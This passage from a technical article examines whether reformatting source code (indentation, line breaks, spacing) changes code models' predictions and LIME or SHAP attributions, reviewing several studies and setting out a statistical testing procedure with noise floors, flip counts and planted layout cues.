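- Masking turns the two versions into different off-distribution inputs, and the model reacts to them differently.
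- The method samples at random and would have given different scores to the same code anyway.

The changed scores can correctly describe how the model treats the two programs only if the model uses layout. Several causes can act at once, and the scores alone aren't enough to identify which is responsible.

### When the model uses layout

Suppose a detector rates how likely a C function is to be vulnerable with this formula:

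```
score = 0.1 + 0.4·D + 0.4·D·L
```

`D` is 1 if the function contains a risky call and 0 if not. `L` is 1 for tab indentation and 0 for spaces. Tabs alone don't change the score, but they double the effect of the call. A function with the call scores 0.9 with tabs and 0.5 with spaces. If the detector labels everything above 0.45 as vulnerable, both versions get the same label.

The SHAP scores depend on whether layout can be a feature. Hiding layout here means replacing tabs with spaces.

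| Layout of the function | Prediction | Call and layout are features | Only the call is a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabs | 0.9 | Call 0.6, layout 0.2 | Call 0.8 |
| Spaces | 0.5 | Call 0.4, layout 0 | Call 0.4 |

In the `strcpy` example, the tabs' share of the attribution goes to the call when layout cannot be a feature, so the call scores 0.8 instead of 0.6. Reindenting the function with spaces then halves the call's score, although the model still labels the function "vulnerable".

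LIME can give the call 0.8 even when layout is a feature. With the distance settings from the previous section's example, the copy with both features hidden has almost no weight. The fitted scores, 0.8 for the call and 0.4 for the tabs, therefore measure how much the prediction changes when LIME hides each feature alone. They add up to more than the prediction, which LIME allows.

The halved score is correct, because the call counts for half as much in the version with spaces. The detector is at fault, because its prediction is an artefact of formatting. But if the call is the only feature, a developer sees its score fall from 0.8 to 0.4 with nothing to show that tabs were involved, and might conclude that the call is less dangerous in this function.

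An unchanged score can also mislead. If the last term of the formula were `0.4·L` instead of `0.4·D·L`, the two predictions would again be 0.9 and 0.5. With the call as the only feature, its score would be 0.4 in both layouts, and the baseline would include the whole effect of the tabs. The explanation would look stable even though the detector relies on tabs as much as on the call.

### When the edit changes the features

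Suppose the detector and the tabs stay the same, but adding or removing a space next to the call's name makes the tokenizer split the name into two tokens. Suppose also that hiding either token has the same effect as hiding the whole call. The detector still gives this function 0.9 and responds to losing the call or the tabs exactly as before.

The SHAP scores still change. The 0.4 that depends only on the call is now split between its two halves, which get 0.2 each. The 0.4 that depends on the call and the tabs together is now split among three features instead of two, and each gets 0.133.

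| Feature | Name in one token | Name in two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.60 | 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.67 |
| Tabs | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The scores of the two halves do not add up to the original 0.60. Summing the scores of a word's pieces, as is usually advised, therefore only partly solves the problem, because the number of pieces also affects how much credit the other features get. The difference is larger in a ranked list, because each half has little more than half of the whole call's score and may fall below features that the whole call would have ranked above.

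With SHAP's partition algorithm, an extra whitespace token can also change the scores by changing which tokens are grouped together. A formatter that splits or joins lines can do the same to explanations that score whole lines.

LIME's default word features avoid this cause. A formatting edit leaves every name, keyword and number unchanged, so both versions contain the same words. If their LIME scores differ, the difference must come from one of the other three causes.

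### When masking produces unusual code

Removing parts of source code rarely leaves normal code. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from code review at Facebook. A model predicts that a proposed change will slow the program down, probably because the change calls a slower function. Replacing the value on the return line with `await 5` produces nonsense. The model may then stop predicting a slowdown simply because its training data contained no such code, and the explanation will attribute the original prediction to the return line instead of the slow function.

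Cito and colleagues therefore looked for small changes that alter the prediction but leave code that someone might write. They masked a few tokens and had a language model fill the gaps. In their example, replacing the slow function with a plausible alternative removed the warning, which suggests that the function had caused it.

They did not vary the layout, but layout helps determine how unusual a masked program looks. For example, the calls `f(n)` and `f( n )` are the same to a compiler. Deleting `n` from the first leaves `f()`, an ordinary call with no arguments. Deleting it from the second leaves `f(  )`, with two spaces between the brackets, which programmers rarely write. A detector could give both complete programs the same probability and still give the two masked programs different ones. The score for `n` would then differ between the two layouts, even though the prediction it is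 supposed to explain is the same.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robin*, a paper on explaining code classifiers, give some idea of how much this matters. One of their classifiers identifies the author of a C++ program, and the other recognizes which programming exercise a C program solves. They removed between an eighth and seven eighths of the features, then compared how often the original classifier and one retrained on programs reduced in the same way still gave the original prediction.

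When they removed features at random, the two rates differed by an average of 9.9 percentage points for the author classifier and 1.7 points for the exercise classifier. So for at least some models, the reaction to missing code can depend noticeably on whether the model was trained on incomplete programs. Retraining also changes a classifier somewhat for other reasons, so off-distribution inputs don't necessarily account for the whole gap.

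### When scores vary between runs

LIME and KernelSHAP rely on random samples, so both can give an unchanged file different scores from one run to the next. SHAP's partition algorithm avoids this source of variation because it builds its groups deterministically.

Comparisons of the highest-scored features are especially sensitive to sampling. Suppose a program has 200 features, of which three clearly matter, and LIME fills the other seven places in its top ten almost at random. Two runs on the same program would share slightly more than three features on average, for a top-k overlap of about 0.19. Someone who ran LIME once before and once after a formatting edit could easily mistake this low overlap for an effect of the edit.

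LIME's instability is probably worse on programs because they have many tokens. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020), a study of models that forecast how business processes develop, found that LIME became less stable as the number of features grew, while SHAP was almost perfectly stable.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) shows how to compare an edit's effect with the noise floor, using census data instead of code. The model, a set of decision trees, used 12 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel left the trained model unchanged but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age range. With three ranges of equal width, for instance, every age under 41.3 became 29.2. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people before and after the change, and reran both methods on the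 original ages to find the noise floor.

| Result across six ways of grouping ages | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Groupings in which the score for age changed by more than the noise floor | 6 | 2 |
| Size of the change relative to the noise floor (median) | 2.4 to 59 times | No larger in four groupings |

The predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people. For 45% to 94%, the class stayed the same, as in the tab example, but the change in the SHAP score for age was larger than 95% of the changes seen in reruns. The order of the features hardly changed, so comparing only the top three would have missed this effect.

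LIME's result doesn't prove that it ignores the grouping of ages. Patel used the same random copies before and after the change in each comparison, which removes much of the sampling noise, but the reruns used different copies. A difference smaller than the noise floor may therefore be real, but a user who runs LIME once on each version couldn't tell it from chance.

KernelSHAP's changes are not errors either. Patel proves that grouping the ages inside the model gives exactly the same KernelSHAP scores as grouping them in the data beforehand. The scores changed because the model in effect used different ages. Reformatting code also gives the model a different input, so a change in scores above the noise floor may correctly reflect that difference. The sizes of the changes in the table don't apply to code, where a file has hundreds of features and the edit affects many of them at once.

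### Robin's test of style changes

A brief search found no study that changes only the formatting of code and measures the effect on LIME or SHAP scores. The closest evidence is the main experiment in *Robin*, which is three years old and covers LIME but not SHAP.

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained the author classifier on 1,632 C++ files by 204 authors, and the exercise classifier on 52,000 C programs for 104 exercises. They rewrote test programs without changing their behaviour and dropped every version that changed the predicted label. For the rest, they compared the ten most important features before and after the rewrite. The table shows the average overlap, with the approximate number of shared features in brackets.

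| Method | Author classifier | Exercise classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.012 (0.2 of 10) | 0.035 (0.7 of 10) |
| LIME | 0.059 (1.1) | 0.096 (1.8) |
| Earlier method for vulnerability detectors | 0.368 (5.4) | 0.385 (5.6) |
| Robin | 0.928 (9.6) | 0.527 (6.9) |

LIME kept only one or two of its ten features. Robin kept most of them because it works quite differently. LIME starts afresh with every program, whereas Robin trains a neural network, the explainer, that selects the important features of any program given to it. Training has three stages:

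1. Robin makes several rewritten copies of each training program and discards those that change the classifier's label.
2. It trains the explainer together with two helper classifiers. One helper predicts the label from the ten selected features, and the other predicts it from all the remaining features.
3. It blends original and rewritten programs, along with their labels, into artificial examples and continues training the explainer on them.

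In the second stage, training alternates between two goals:

```
helper classifiers:  minimize  L_s + L_u
explainer:           minimize  L_s - L_u + L_diff
```

`L_s` is the error of the helper that reads the selected features, and `L_u` is the error of the one that reads the rest. Both helpers are trained to be accurate, while the explainer is trained to give the first helper all the useful features and the second none. `L_diff` is 1 minus the average overlap between the features selected for a program and for its rewritten copies, so it penalizes the explainer whenever a rewrite changes the selection. Because the helpers are trained on incomplete programs, these are no longer off-distribution for them.

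Most of the stability remains without `L_diff` and the blended examples. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed both, the overlap was still 0.907 for the author classifier and 0.493 for the exercise classifier. Using one trained network for all programs seems to matter more than training it to be stable. Such a network doesn't need to draw new random copies for each explanation, and it may learn to favour the same features in many programs. In the extreme case, an explainer that selected the same ten features every time would have perfect overlap but be useless.

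Overlap is therefore meaningful only if the features are also shown to matter to the classifier. Robin's results on this are mixed. A new classifier trained on its selected features agreed with the author classifier on 92.65% of programs, but the author classifier, given only those features, kept its prediction on 13.73%. The gap could arise because inputs reduced to those features are unlike the author classifier's training data. The choice of features might also reveal the label, since Robin's training rewards any choice from which a helper model can predict it.

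Robin's advantage in stability also depends on the model. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the author classifier's recurrent network with two other types, Robin's overlap fell to 0.492 and 0.330, compared with 0.381 and 0.306 for the earlier method and 0.265 and 0.059 for LIME. LIME's 0.059 may be a mistake, because it matches LIME's score for the original network to four decimal places, which would be a strange coincidence for a random method applied to two different models.

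### What LIME's low overlap says about formatting

These figures don't show that reformatting alone changes nearly everything in a program's LIME explanation, mainly because the overlap scores mix the effects of layout changes with those of other edits. Robin makes its training copies by changing four style attributes chosen at random from a list that covers layout, vocabulary, syntax and semantics. One of the printed examples removes a global declaration, and another renames every variable.

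Layout cannot have contributed to changes in the exercise classifier's attributions, because that classifier takes syntax trees as input and formatting edits leave those unchanged. If Li, Zhang and colleagues had only reindented the programs, any difference between two LIME explanations would have been sampling noise. The author classifier uses lexical features, weighted by how often they occur in a file and how rare they are elsewhere. Li, Zhang and colleagues do not state whether these features include whitespace. If they don't, layout could not have affected that classifier either.

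They also did not run LIME twice on the same unchanged program, so it is unknown how much its selected features vary without an edit. They attribute its low overlap to uncertainty in the method, which can select different features when it explains the same code again. Their other results are consistent with this explanation. Given only LIME's ten features, the author classifier kept its prediction for 0.49% of programs, compared with 1.96% for ten random features. For the exercise classifier, the figures were 7.98% and 10.29%. If LIME's selections were no more useful than random ones, two runs would probably share few features even without an edit.

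The filter on labels removes the clearest cases in which the model reacted to the rewrite, but a prediction can still fall from 0.9 to 0.5, as in the tab example, and then the explanation ought to change. This is a particular problem for the author classifier, because style is legitimate evidence of who wrote a program. If a rewrite removes a programmer's favourite habit and the classifier relies on other clues instead, a good explanation should report the new clues, but Robin's `L_diff` would count that as an error.

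The nearest comparison for SHAP comes from ordinary prose. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) reports a test on slightly reworded documents, again excluding those whose label changed. SHAP's explanations were more stable than LIME's overall, but the difference was smaller in this test, which depends less on whether repeated runs agree. This suggests that part of LIME's apparent sensitivity to edits comes from its own random sampling.

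### Reliance on indentation and punctuation

Another way to look for layout's influence is to explain many predictions and count which kinds of token matter most. Palacio, Khati and colleagues (2025), in *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations*, did this for codeparrot-small, a 110-million-parameter model that writes Python. They used their own method, CodeQ, instead of LIME or SHAP. For each token the model generated, CodeQ starts with no context and adds earlier tokens one at a time, always choosing the one that most increases the probability of the generated token. It stops when the model would predict that token from the selected ones alone. This small set is called a rationale.

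Such fragments differ from the complete files the model was trained on, so Palacio and colleagues first trained it for 60,000 more steps on input with missing words. They then collected rationales for four kinds of prompt, with 100 programs each and 30 repetitions, and sorted the selected tokens into categories such as loops, operators and punctuation.

Indentation and punctuation were among the most frequent categories, while conditionals and Boolean expressions appeared less often. Palacio and colleagues conclude that the model may suffer from overinterpretation, relying on tokens that carry little meaning. In one example, the rationale for the keyword `else` includes a newline.

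The frequencies are raw counts, however, and indentation and punctuation are common in any program. If a third of a prompt's tokens are punctuation, a method that selected tokens at random would select punctuation a third of the time. The counts would show heavy reliance on a category only if its share of the selected tokens exceeded its share of the prompt. The later version of the paper mentions indentation in its abstract, but its frequency table has no row for indentation.

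A category's frequency also doesn't show how influential it is. Palacio and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a category appeared and how high its probabilities were in the rationales. The most frequent categories tended to have lower probabilities than the rare ones, with upper quartiles of 0.05 and 0.064.

In Python, a competent model should use the newline and the spaces before an `else`, because they determine which `if` it belongs to. The finding would be a formatting artefact only if the model depended on something optional, such as four spaces per level instead of two. Palacio and colleagues made no formatting edits, so their results cannot distinguish reliance on Python's syntax from reliance on optional formatting.

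Other global explanations leave out layout. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) compares eight authorship models using Integrated Gradients, which computes attribution scores from a model's gradients instead of from masked copies. It then averages the scores over categories of the syntax tree. The scores for CodeBERT and three related models were spread fairly evenly over the categories, while models whose scores were concentrated in a few were easier to mislead with adversarial edits. The paper treats this as a direct explanation of the difference in robustness, but the evidence is only a correlation across eight models that also differ in size and design. Because the categories come from the syntax tree, the averages can't show how much a model relies on indentation width or optional spaces.

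### An untested claim about token scores

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) appears to supply the missing evidence. It claims that token-level attribution methods often fluctuate under superficial edits, unlike its own method. That method groups the model's internal representations of tokens into 350 clusters instead of scoring the parts of an input. The clusters often correspond to recognizable concepts, such as comparison operators or mathematical functions.

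They measured the stability of these clusters by editing the code, clustering the tokens again, matching each old cluster with a new one and calculating the average overlap. Subtracting this average from 1 gives their sensitivity index, where 0 means that the clusters did not change. Renaming variables gave about 0.32, and reordering statements, the most disruptive edit, gave 0.47. The other edits include negating Boolean expressions and inserting statements that do nothing, and none of the edits changes only the layout.

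Even for the clusters, the headline average of 0.288 is a little flattering. It matches the mean of all 14 rows in the results, but three of those rows compare differently trained versions of the model, and two of the three have an index of exactly 0. The 11 code edits alone average 0.312.

The paper reports no measurement to support the claim about attribution methods. Sharma and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to explain how a classifier recognized programming languages, but they did not compare the attribution scores before and after an edit.

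## How to test for formatting artefacts

A test for formatting artefacts in predictions and attributions can follow six steps:

1. Put the programs in a known layout and choose the edits.
2. Check that each edit leaves the program's tokens and behaviour unchanged.
3. Run the model again on the unedited programs to measure the noise floor.
4. Apply one type of edit at a time and count the flips in each direction.
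5. Correct for the number of edits, and check whether input length explains the result.
6. Compare the attributions token by token, again with reruns as the reference.

For classifiers, two further tests can show whether layout predicts the label and whether the model uses layout. In a third, the tester plants a layout cue to check whether the explainer can find such a cue.

### Choosing the edits

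If all programs start in the same layout, each formatting edit makes the same kind of change in every program. Pan and colleagues followed Google's style guides for Java, C++ and C#, and PEP 8 for Python. However, standardizing the files also removes the project-specific layout that a classifier might use as a shortcut, so a test that compares the original files with formatted ones is worth including.

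The edits should include changes that formatters make, such as switching from four spaces to two, moving opening braces to their own line, or wrapping lines at 80 characters instead of 100. These show what a developer is likely to run into. Rare edits, such as adding a space inside empty brackets, show how far the model's stability extends. The line split in ReCode is also rare. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which uses the same edit, describes it as cutting the longest line in the middle, whereas a formatter would normally break the line after a comma or next to an operator.

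A test should report results for common and rare formatting edits separately, because pooling them can make a model look fragile due to layouts that hardly anyone uses. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction for tabular data in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* They separate altered inputs that resemble the real data from random ones that may not, and they expect explanations to be more robust to the realistic changes.

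### Checking that only the layout changed

Running a real formatter doesn't guarantee a pure formatting edit. Black, a popular Python formatter, also changes single quotation marks to double ones and can add commas or parentheses when it wraps a line. clang-format can reorder the `#include` lines of a C file. Comparing lexical tokens before and after catches all of these. In Python, the standard library is enough:

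```python
import io, tokenize as tk

def tokens(code):
    layout = {tk.INDENT, tk.DEDENT, tk.NEWLINE}
    return [(t.type, "" if t.type in layout else t.string)
            for t in tk.generate_tokens(io.StringIO(code).readline)
            if t.type != tk.NL]
```

Two versions pass if `tokens` returns the same list for both. The function skips `NL` tokens, which mark blank lines and line breaks inside brackets. It also ignores the text of `INDENT` tokens, because that text is the indentation itself and changes with its width.

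Comparing tokens can miss a change in what the code does. Since version 3.12, Python's tokenizer has split f-strings into parts, so `f"{x = }"` and `f"{x=}"` give the same tokens although they produce different text. Comparing the syntax trees with `ast.dump(ast.parse(code))` catches that case, because the tree stores the text `x = ` with its spaces. The tree comparison misses changes to comments, quotation marks and redundant parentheses, which the token comparison catches. Both checks take milliseconds, so there is little reason not to run both.

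Running the program's tests is a useful addition where layout can affect behaviour without changing the tokens, as with C macros that turn their arguments into strings. Tests alone are weaker evidence than matching tokens. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) relies on tests because its rewrites change the code much more deeply than formatting edits do, for example by moving it into nested functions, and no program can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. Formatting edits avoid this problem because a compiler that receives the same tokens will nearly always build the same program.

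Comparing only non-whitespace characters is too weak a check. Xu and colleagues designed their layout erasure to keep those characters identical, but the check would also treat `static void` and `staticvoid` as identical. It would even accept a Python file that had lost all its indentation, and therefore its block structure.

Some edits don't change every program. For example, a rule about empty brackets does nothing to a function without any. Hooda and colleagues counted a rewrite only if it changed the program and the tests still passed. Across the 20 rewrites they had a language model design, the number of programs that met both conditions ranged from 11 to 840 out of 1,000. Flip rates for edits with such different coverage describe different sets of programs, so a report should give the denominator with each rate.

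It also helps to compare the token IDs that reach the model. If they are the same for both versions of the code, the model received the same input twice, so any change in its answer is noise.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor for predictions is the flip rate between two runs on the same unedited programs. A local classifier usually gives the same answer each time, and rerunning a small sample is enough to confirm this. Chat models need a full rerun, because even at temperature 0 GPT-4 sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt about vulnerabilities.

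The reruns should use the same settings as the runs on the edited programs. With a hosted model, it is safer to run the originals, the reruns and the edited versions in a random order. Otherwise, if the provider updates the model during the test, the update could look like an effect of the edit.

### Counting the flips

Suppose an edit changes 500 programs and a classifier gives these results:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
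|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 372 | 20 |
| **Wrong before** | 8 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 78.4% to 76.0%, or 2.4 points. The flip rate is 28 out of 500, or 5.6%.

McNemar's test checks whether the fall could be chance. It ignores the 472 programs whose result stayed the same, because they contain no information about the direction of change. If the edit made no difference to accuracy, each of the 28 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often 28 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 8:

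```
p = 2 · [ C(28,0) + C(28,1) + ... + C(28,8) ] / 2^28  ≈  0.036
```

A split this uneven would happen by chance about 3.6% of the time, which is moderate evidence that the edit lowers accuracy. An ordinary comparison of two percentages would miss the effect because it would treat the 500 results before the edit and the 500 after it as separate samples, even though they come from the same programs.

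If the flips had split 14 to 14, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 1, although the flip rate would still be 5.6%. To test for instability, compare the edit with a rerun. Suppose the rerun of the same 500 programs gives these flips relative to the first run:

| Result differs from the first run | Programs |
|---|---|
| Only after the edit | 22 |
| Only in the rerun | 9 |
| In both | 6 |
| In neither | 463 |

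The edit's flip rate is again 28 out of 500, or 5.6%, and the noise floor is 15 out of 500, or 3.0%. If the edit had no effect, a program that flipped in only one of the two runs would be equally likely to appear in either of the first two rows. The same coin-toss calculation for 22 against 9 gives a p-value of about 0.029. The edit therefore appears to cause some flips, but the model would produce more than half of the 5.6% without it.

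These calculations need one result per program. Five randomly edited copies of one function are not independent evidence, because a borderline prediction may flip in all of them. The simplest solution is to use one copy of each program. With more copies, one can repeatedly draw whole programs at random, with all their copies, and recalculate the flip rate each time to see how much it varies. Patel handled repeated explanations of the same person this way.

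### Testing several edits

Each edit should have its own run, because a test that changes indentation, line breaks and operator spacing together can't show which one matters. A formatter that makes all these changes is still worth testing as a whole, since that is how people use it.

The more edits a test includes, the more likely it is that one appears harmful by chance. With ten independent tests and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Holm's method, which Patel used, corrects for this. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. With five edits, the result might be:

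| Edit | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank line at the end of the prompt | 0.001 | 0.05 / 5 = 0.010 | Significant |
| Lines wrapped at 80 characters | 0.012 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| Spaces to tabs | 0.036 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.017 | Not significant |
| Braces on their own line | 0.20 | Not tested | Not significant |
| Two-space indentation | 0.60 | Not tested | Not significant |

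After correction, the tab edit, with 20 losses and 8 gains, would no longer count as a clear finding. The evidence is too weak when four other edits were tested too, but this doesn't show that tabs are harmless. Someone who decided before seeing any results that they cared only about tabs could fairly use the uncorrected p-value of 0.036.

Worst-case scores like those in ReCode count a problem as failed if any version of it fails, so they tend to get worse as the tester adds edits. They don't measure the average effect of one edit, and two such scores are comparable only if they cover the same number of versions.

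### Separating layout from length

Many formatting edits change the number of subword tokens, so each result should include the token counts of the original and reformatted versions and whether the input limit truncated either one. Programs truncated in either version belong in a separate group, because the model did not receive the same code both times.

Length may still matter below the limit, since extra tokens shift the position of everything after them. One control is to pad the unedited program with blank lines. If reindenting adds 60 tokens, adding about 60 tokens of blank lines at the top of the file shifts the code by a similar distance without changing its indentation. If the padding causes as many flips as the reindenting, length or position is a likely explanation. The control isn't perfect because blank lines are layout too, and a large gap at the top of a file may itself affect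 the model's predictions.

Some formatting edits don't change the number of tokens. For example, if a tokenizer has a single token for each length of indentation, changing the indentation from four spaces to two replaces tokens without adding or removing any, so a change in length cannot cause any flips. Including at least one such edit in the test is easier than correcting for length afterwards.

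For a classifier, a second model given only the number of lines or tokens shows how well length alone predicts the label. Xu and colleagues included this control and found that it scored close to chance in most of their categories. If such a model scored well, a whitespace test that includes the line count would mostly measure length.

### Testing whether a classifier relies on layout

A low flip rate is reassuring only for the edits in the test. Two other tests look for the shortcut more directly.

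One test is to train a simple classifier on whitespace features alone, such as average indentation and the share of blank lines, using the same training and test files as the model being studied. A high score shows that layout predicts the label in this dataset, but not that the model uses layout, because its predictions may rest on better evidence in the code. A low score isn't conclusive either, because the classifier may lack the relevant layout features. The probe by Xu and colleagues, for example, had none for operator spacing or brace placement.

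Such a classifier can also score well even when formatting doesn't differ. Deeply nested code has deep indentation in every style, so average indentation partly measures how complicated a function is. Running one formatter over all the files and retraining the whitespace classifier separates the effect of code structure from that of formatting. If its AUROC is 0.65 on the original files and 0.61 on the formatted ones, most of its advantage over guessing (0.5) comes from the structure of the code, and only the remaining 0.04 can come from formatting choices.

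The other test is to remove the layout from the test files and measure the unchanged model's accuracy on them again. Unlike the whitespace classifier, this tests the model itself. But a drop in accuracy can mean either that the model relied on layout or that it performs poorly on code without any. Reformatting the files in a standard style instead keeps them closer to normal code, which makes the second explanation less likely.

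A model may also rely on formatting even if removing it barely lowers accuracy. Suppose a vulnerability detector recognizes a project by both its tabs and the prefix on its function names. Without the tabs, the detector can still use the prefix, so accuracy hardly changes. One can test for this by also renaming the functions to remove the prefix, then comparing how much accuracy drops when tabs are removed from the renamed files and from the originals. Renaming isn't a formatting edit, but here its only purpose is to remove the other clue.

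### Matching tokens across layouts

Attributions for two versions of a program can be compared only if the scores refer to the same parts of the code. If the edit preserves the lexical tokens, they can be matched by position, so the tenth token in one version corresponds to the tenth in the other, even if the line breaks differ. Matching by line number fails when a formatter splits a line, and matching by text fails when a name occurs more than once.

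Subword scores must first be added up within each lexical token, using the character positions that most tokenizers can report. A subword token sometimes covers parts of two lexical tokens, and then the comparison has to treat them as one unit in both layouts. For the line `if f(n):`, a tokenizer might produce this (␣ marks a space):

| Unit to compare | Subword tokens in `if f(n):` | Subword tokens in `if f( n ):` |
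|---|---|---|
| `if` | `if` | `if` |
| `f` | `␣f` | `␣f` |
| `(` and `n` | `(n` | `(`, `␣n` |
| `)` and `:` | `):` | `␣):` |

Tokens that contain only whitespace have no counterpart, so their scores go into a separate total for layout. If that total is large in Java or C, where indentation has no meaning, the explanation alone is evidence of a formatting artefact.

Adding up the pieces doesn't fully undo the effect of tokenization, as the earlier SHAP example with a split name showed. If the explainer allows it, it is better to use lexical tokens as the features, so that the explainer always hides a whole token. Layout can then be one extra feature, which the explainer hides by switching the program to the reference layout instead of deleting the spaces. This keeps the number of features the same in both versions and avoids most of the broken code that deleting whitespace causes.

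The sampling settings and the method of hiding features must also stay the same. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that explanations of image classifiers can change a great deal with such settings, and that average accuracy scores for the explanations did not reveal these changes, much as a model's average accuracy can hide flips in its predictions.

### Comparing attributions with reruns

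Attributions need their own baseline for random variation, because a feature's LIME score can change in size or even in sign from one run to the next, as Vascotto and colleagues point out.

Suppose two runs on the unedited program share seven of their ten highest-scored tokens. The two lists contain 13 distinct tokens, so the top-k overlap is 7/13, or 0.54. If the lists from before and after an edit share six tokens, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. That looks like a large change on its own, but the edit accounts for a difference of only one token compared with the reruns.

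One program isn't enough to show whether that difference is real. With, say, 200 programs, one can take each program's overlap between reruns, subtract its overlap after the edit, and test whether the differences tend to be above zero. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Patel used for a similar comparison, does this by ranking the differences by size. More samples per explanation also help, because they raise the overlap between reruns and make a small effect from the edit easier to see.

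Every run should use a new random seed, unlike in Patel's study, so that both overlaps contain the same amount of sampling noise.

Overlap also ignores the size of the scores. If the score for `strcpy` falls from 0.8 to 0.4 but the token stays at the top of the list, the overlap doesn't change. A full comparison should include the change in score for each matched token.

Patel's study is the best recent example of this step, although it uses tabular data and a random forest, which works quite differently from a language model. Patel ran KernelSHAP three times and LIME five times on each person's unchanged data. With the scores rescaled so that their absolute values add up to 100%, the score for age typically moved by 0.09 percentage points between two runs in KernelSHAP and by 0.44 in LIME. Grouping the ages into three equal ranges moved it by 5.16 points in KernelSHAP and 1.15 in LIME, well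 above the variation between runs. With ten equal ranges, LIME's score moved by only 0.05 points, which is less than it moved between runs, but a study without reruns might have reported this as an effect.

Patel counts a change as large if it exceeds 95% of the changes between reruns, and this limit works for code too. It gives an easily understood measure of an edit's effect, the share of programs whose explanations change by more than the limit. About 5% of programs would exceed the limit even if the edit had no effect, so only a share clearly above 5% is evidence that the edit changed the explanations.

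Patel's 12 features have 4,096 combinations, and KernelSHAP sampled 1,500 of them. For a function with 200 tokens, 1,500 samples would cover almost none of the combinations, so the scores would probably vary more between runs. Each combination of model, explainer and sample size needs its own floor.

### Relative stability

An explanation should change if the model's behaviour does. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, introduced relative stability to take this into account. It divides the change in the explanation by the change in something else: the input, the model's internal representation of it, or the model's output. The output version is the easiest to use for code:

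```
                           || (e(x) - e(x')) / e(x) ||
ROS  =  max over x'  of   -------------------------------
                           max( || h(x) - h(x') ||, ε )
```

- `x` is the original program and `x'` an edited version with the same predicted label.
- `e(x)` is the list of attribution scores. The division by `e(x)` is done score by score, so the top line measures relative changes.
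- `h(x)` is the model's output before it becomes a probability.
- `||...||` is the length of a list of numbers, for example the square root of the sum of their squares.
- `ε` is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable explanation. The other two versions replace the denominator with the relative change in the input or in the representation. Neither suits formatting edits well, because the two programs differ in length and can't be subtracted directly.

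Suppose a program has two matched tokens whose scores change from 0.40 to 0.30 and from 0.10 to 0.12. The relative changes are −25% and +20%, and the numerator is 0.32. If the model's output changed by 0.5, dividing by that change gives 0.64. If the output changed by only 0.01, the same change in the explanation gives 32, because the change in the model's behaviour accounts for almost none of it.

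The formula can give misleading results for code because most tokens in a program have scores near zero, and a tiny score can change by a huge percentage. A third token that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 would raise the first result from 0.64 to 4.05, although nobody reading the explanation would notice the change. Leaving out tokens below a minimum score, chosen in advance, avoids this.

The formula doesn't account for noise in the explainer either. When the program is unchanged, the denominator is just `ε`, so even slight variation between reruns gives a very large value. A better approach is to use the numerator alone, with its value across reruns as the noise floor for its value across edits.

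The maximum also depends only on the worst edit and grows with the number of edits. The robustness measure of Vascotto and colleagues instead averages over altered inputs, which better reflects a typical edit but can hide a rare failure.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the metric on three tabular datasets, with 50 slightly altered versions of each of 100 inputs. None of the methods, which included LIME and SHAP, was completely stable. Requiring the same predicted label excludes the edits that affected the model most, as does the condition on labels in Robin, so the number of excluded programs should be reported with the result.

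### Stable explanations can be wrong

All these comparisons measure how much an explanation changes, not whether it is correct. If a detector relies on tabs but an explainer always highlights the call to `strcpy`, the explanation is wrong even though it stays the same in every layout.

Other signs of quality don't show whether an attribution is a formatting artefact. LIME reports how well its linear model fits the altered copies, but in Patel's experiment the median fit stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 whether or not the score for age had moved beyond the noise floor. Agreement between explainers is also weak evidence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP and other methods on features inside GPT-2 that help it recognize positive and negative reviews. The methods agreed with one another (correlations between 0.42 and 0.80) but agreed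 poorly with the effects of switching the features off or strengthening them.

Testing an explainer requires a case in which the right answer is known. Vitale and colleagues created one by inserting text that did not change the output, which shows whether an explainer gives low scores to irrelevant features. Testing whether it gives high scores to an important layout cue requires training a model that is known to use one.

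### Planting a layout cue

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed such a test for ordinary text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They copied some examples from two datasets of film reviews and one of toxic comments, inserted an artificial word into the copies, and set the labels according to that word, regardless of the rest of the text. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. The researchers then trained one model on the originals and copies together, and another on the originals only.

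Before judging any explainer, the researchers checked that the models had learned the cue. On a test set where every example contained a cue, models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. This difference shows that the cue determined the predictions and that nothing else in those examples revealed the label. Accuracy on normal examples fell by an average of at most 0.6 points, so the models could still do their original task.

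Two measures then show whether an explainer finds the cue. For a cue of *k* tokens, precision@k is the share of the *k* highest-scored tokens that belong to the cue. Mean rank is the average number of top-scored tokens one has to check to find the whole cue. If the cue is a single token ranked fifth, precision@1 is 0 and the rank is 5.

Some of the most popular configurations did badly even with simple cues, while a method that others had judged too simple worked very well for BERT. Details such as the baseline could matter as much as the choice of method. An explainer's settings therefore need to be tested rather than taken from a library's defaults.

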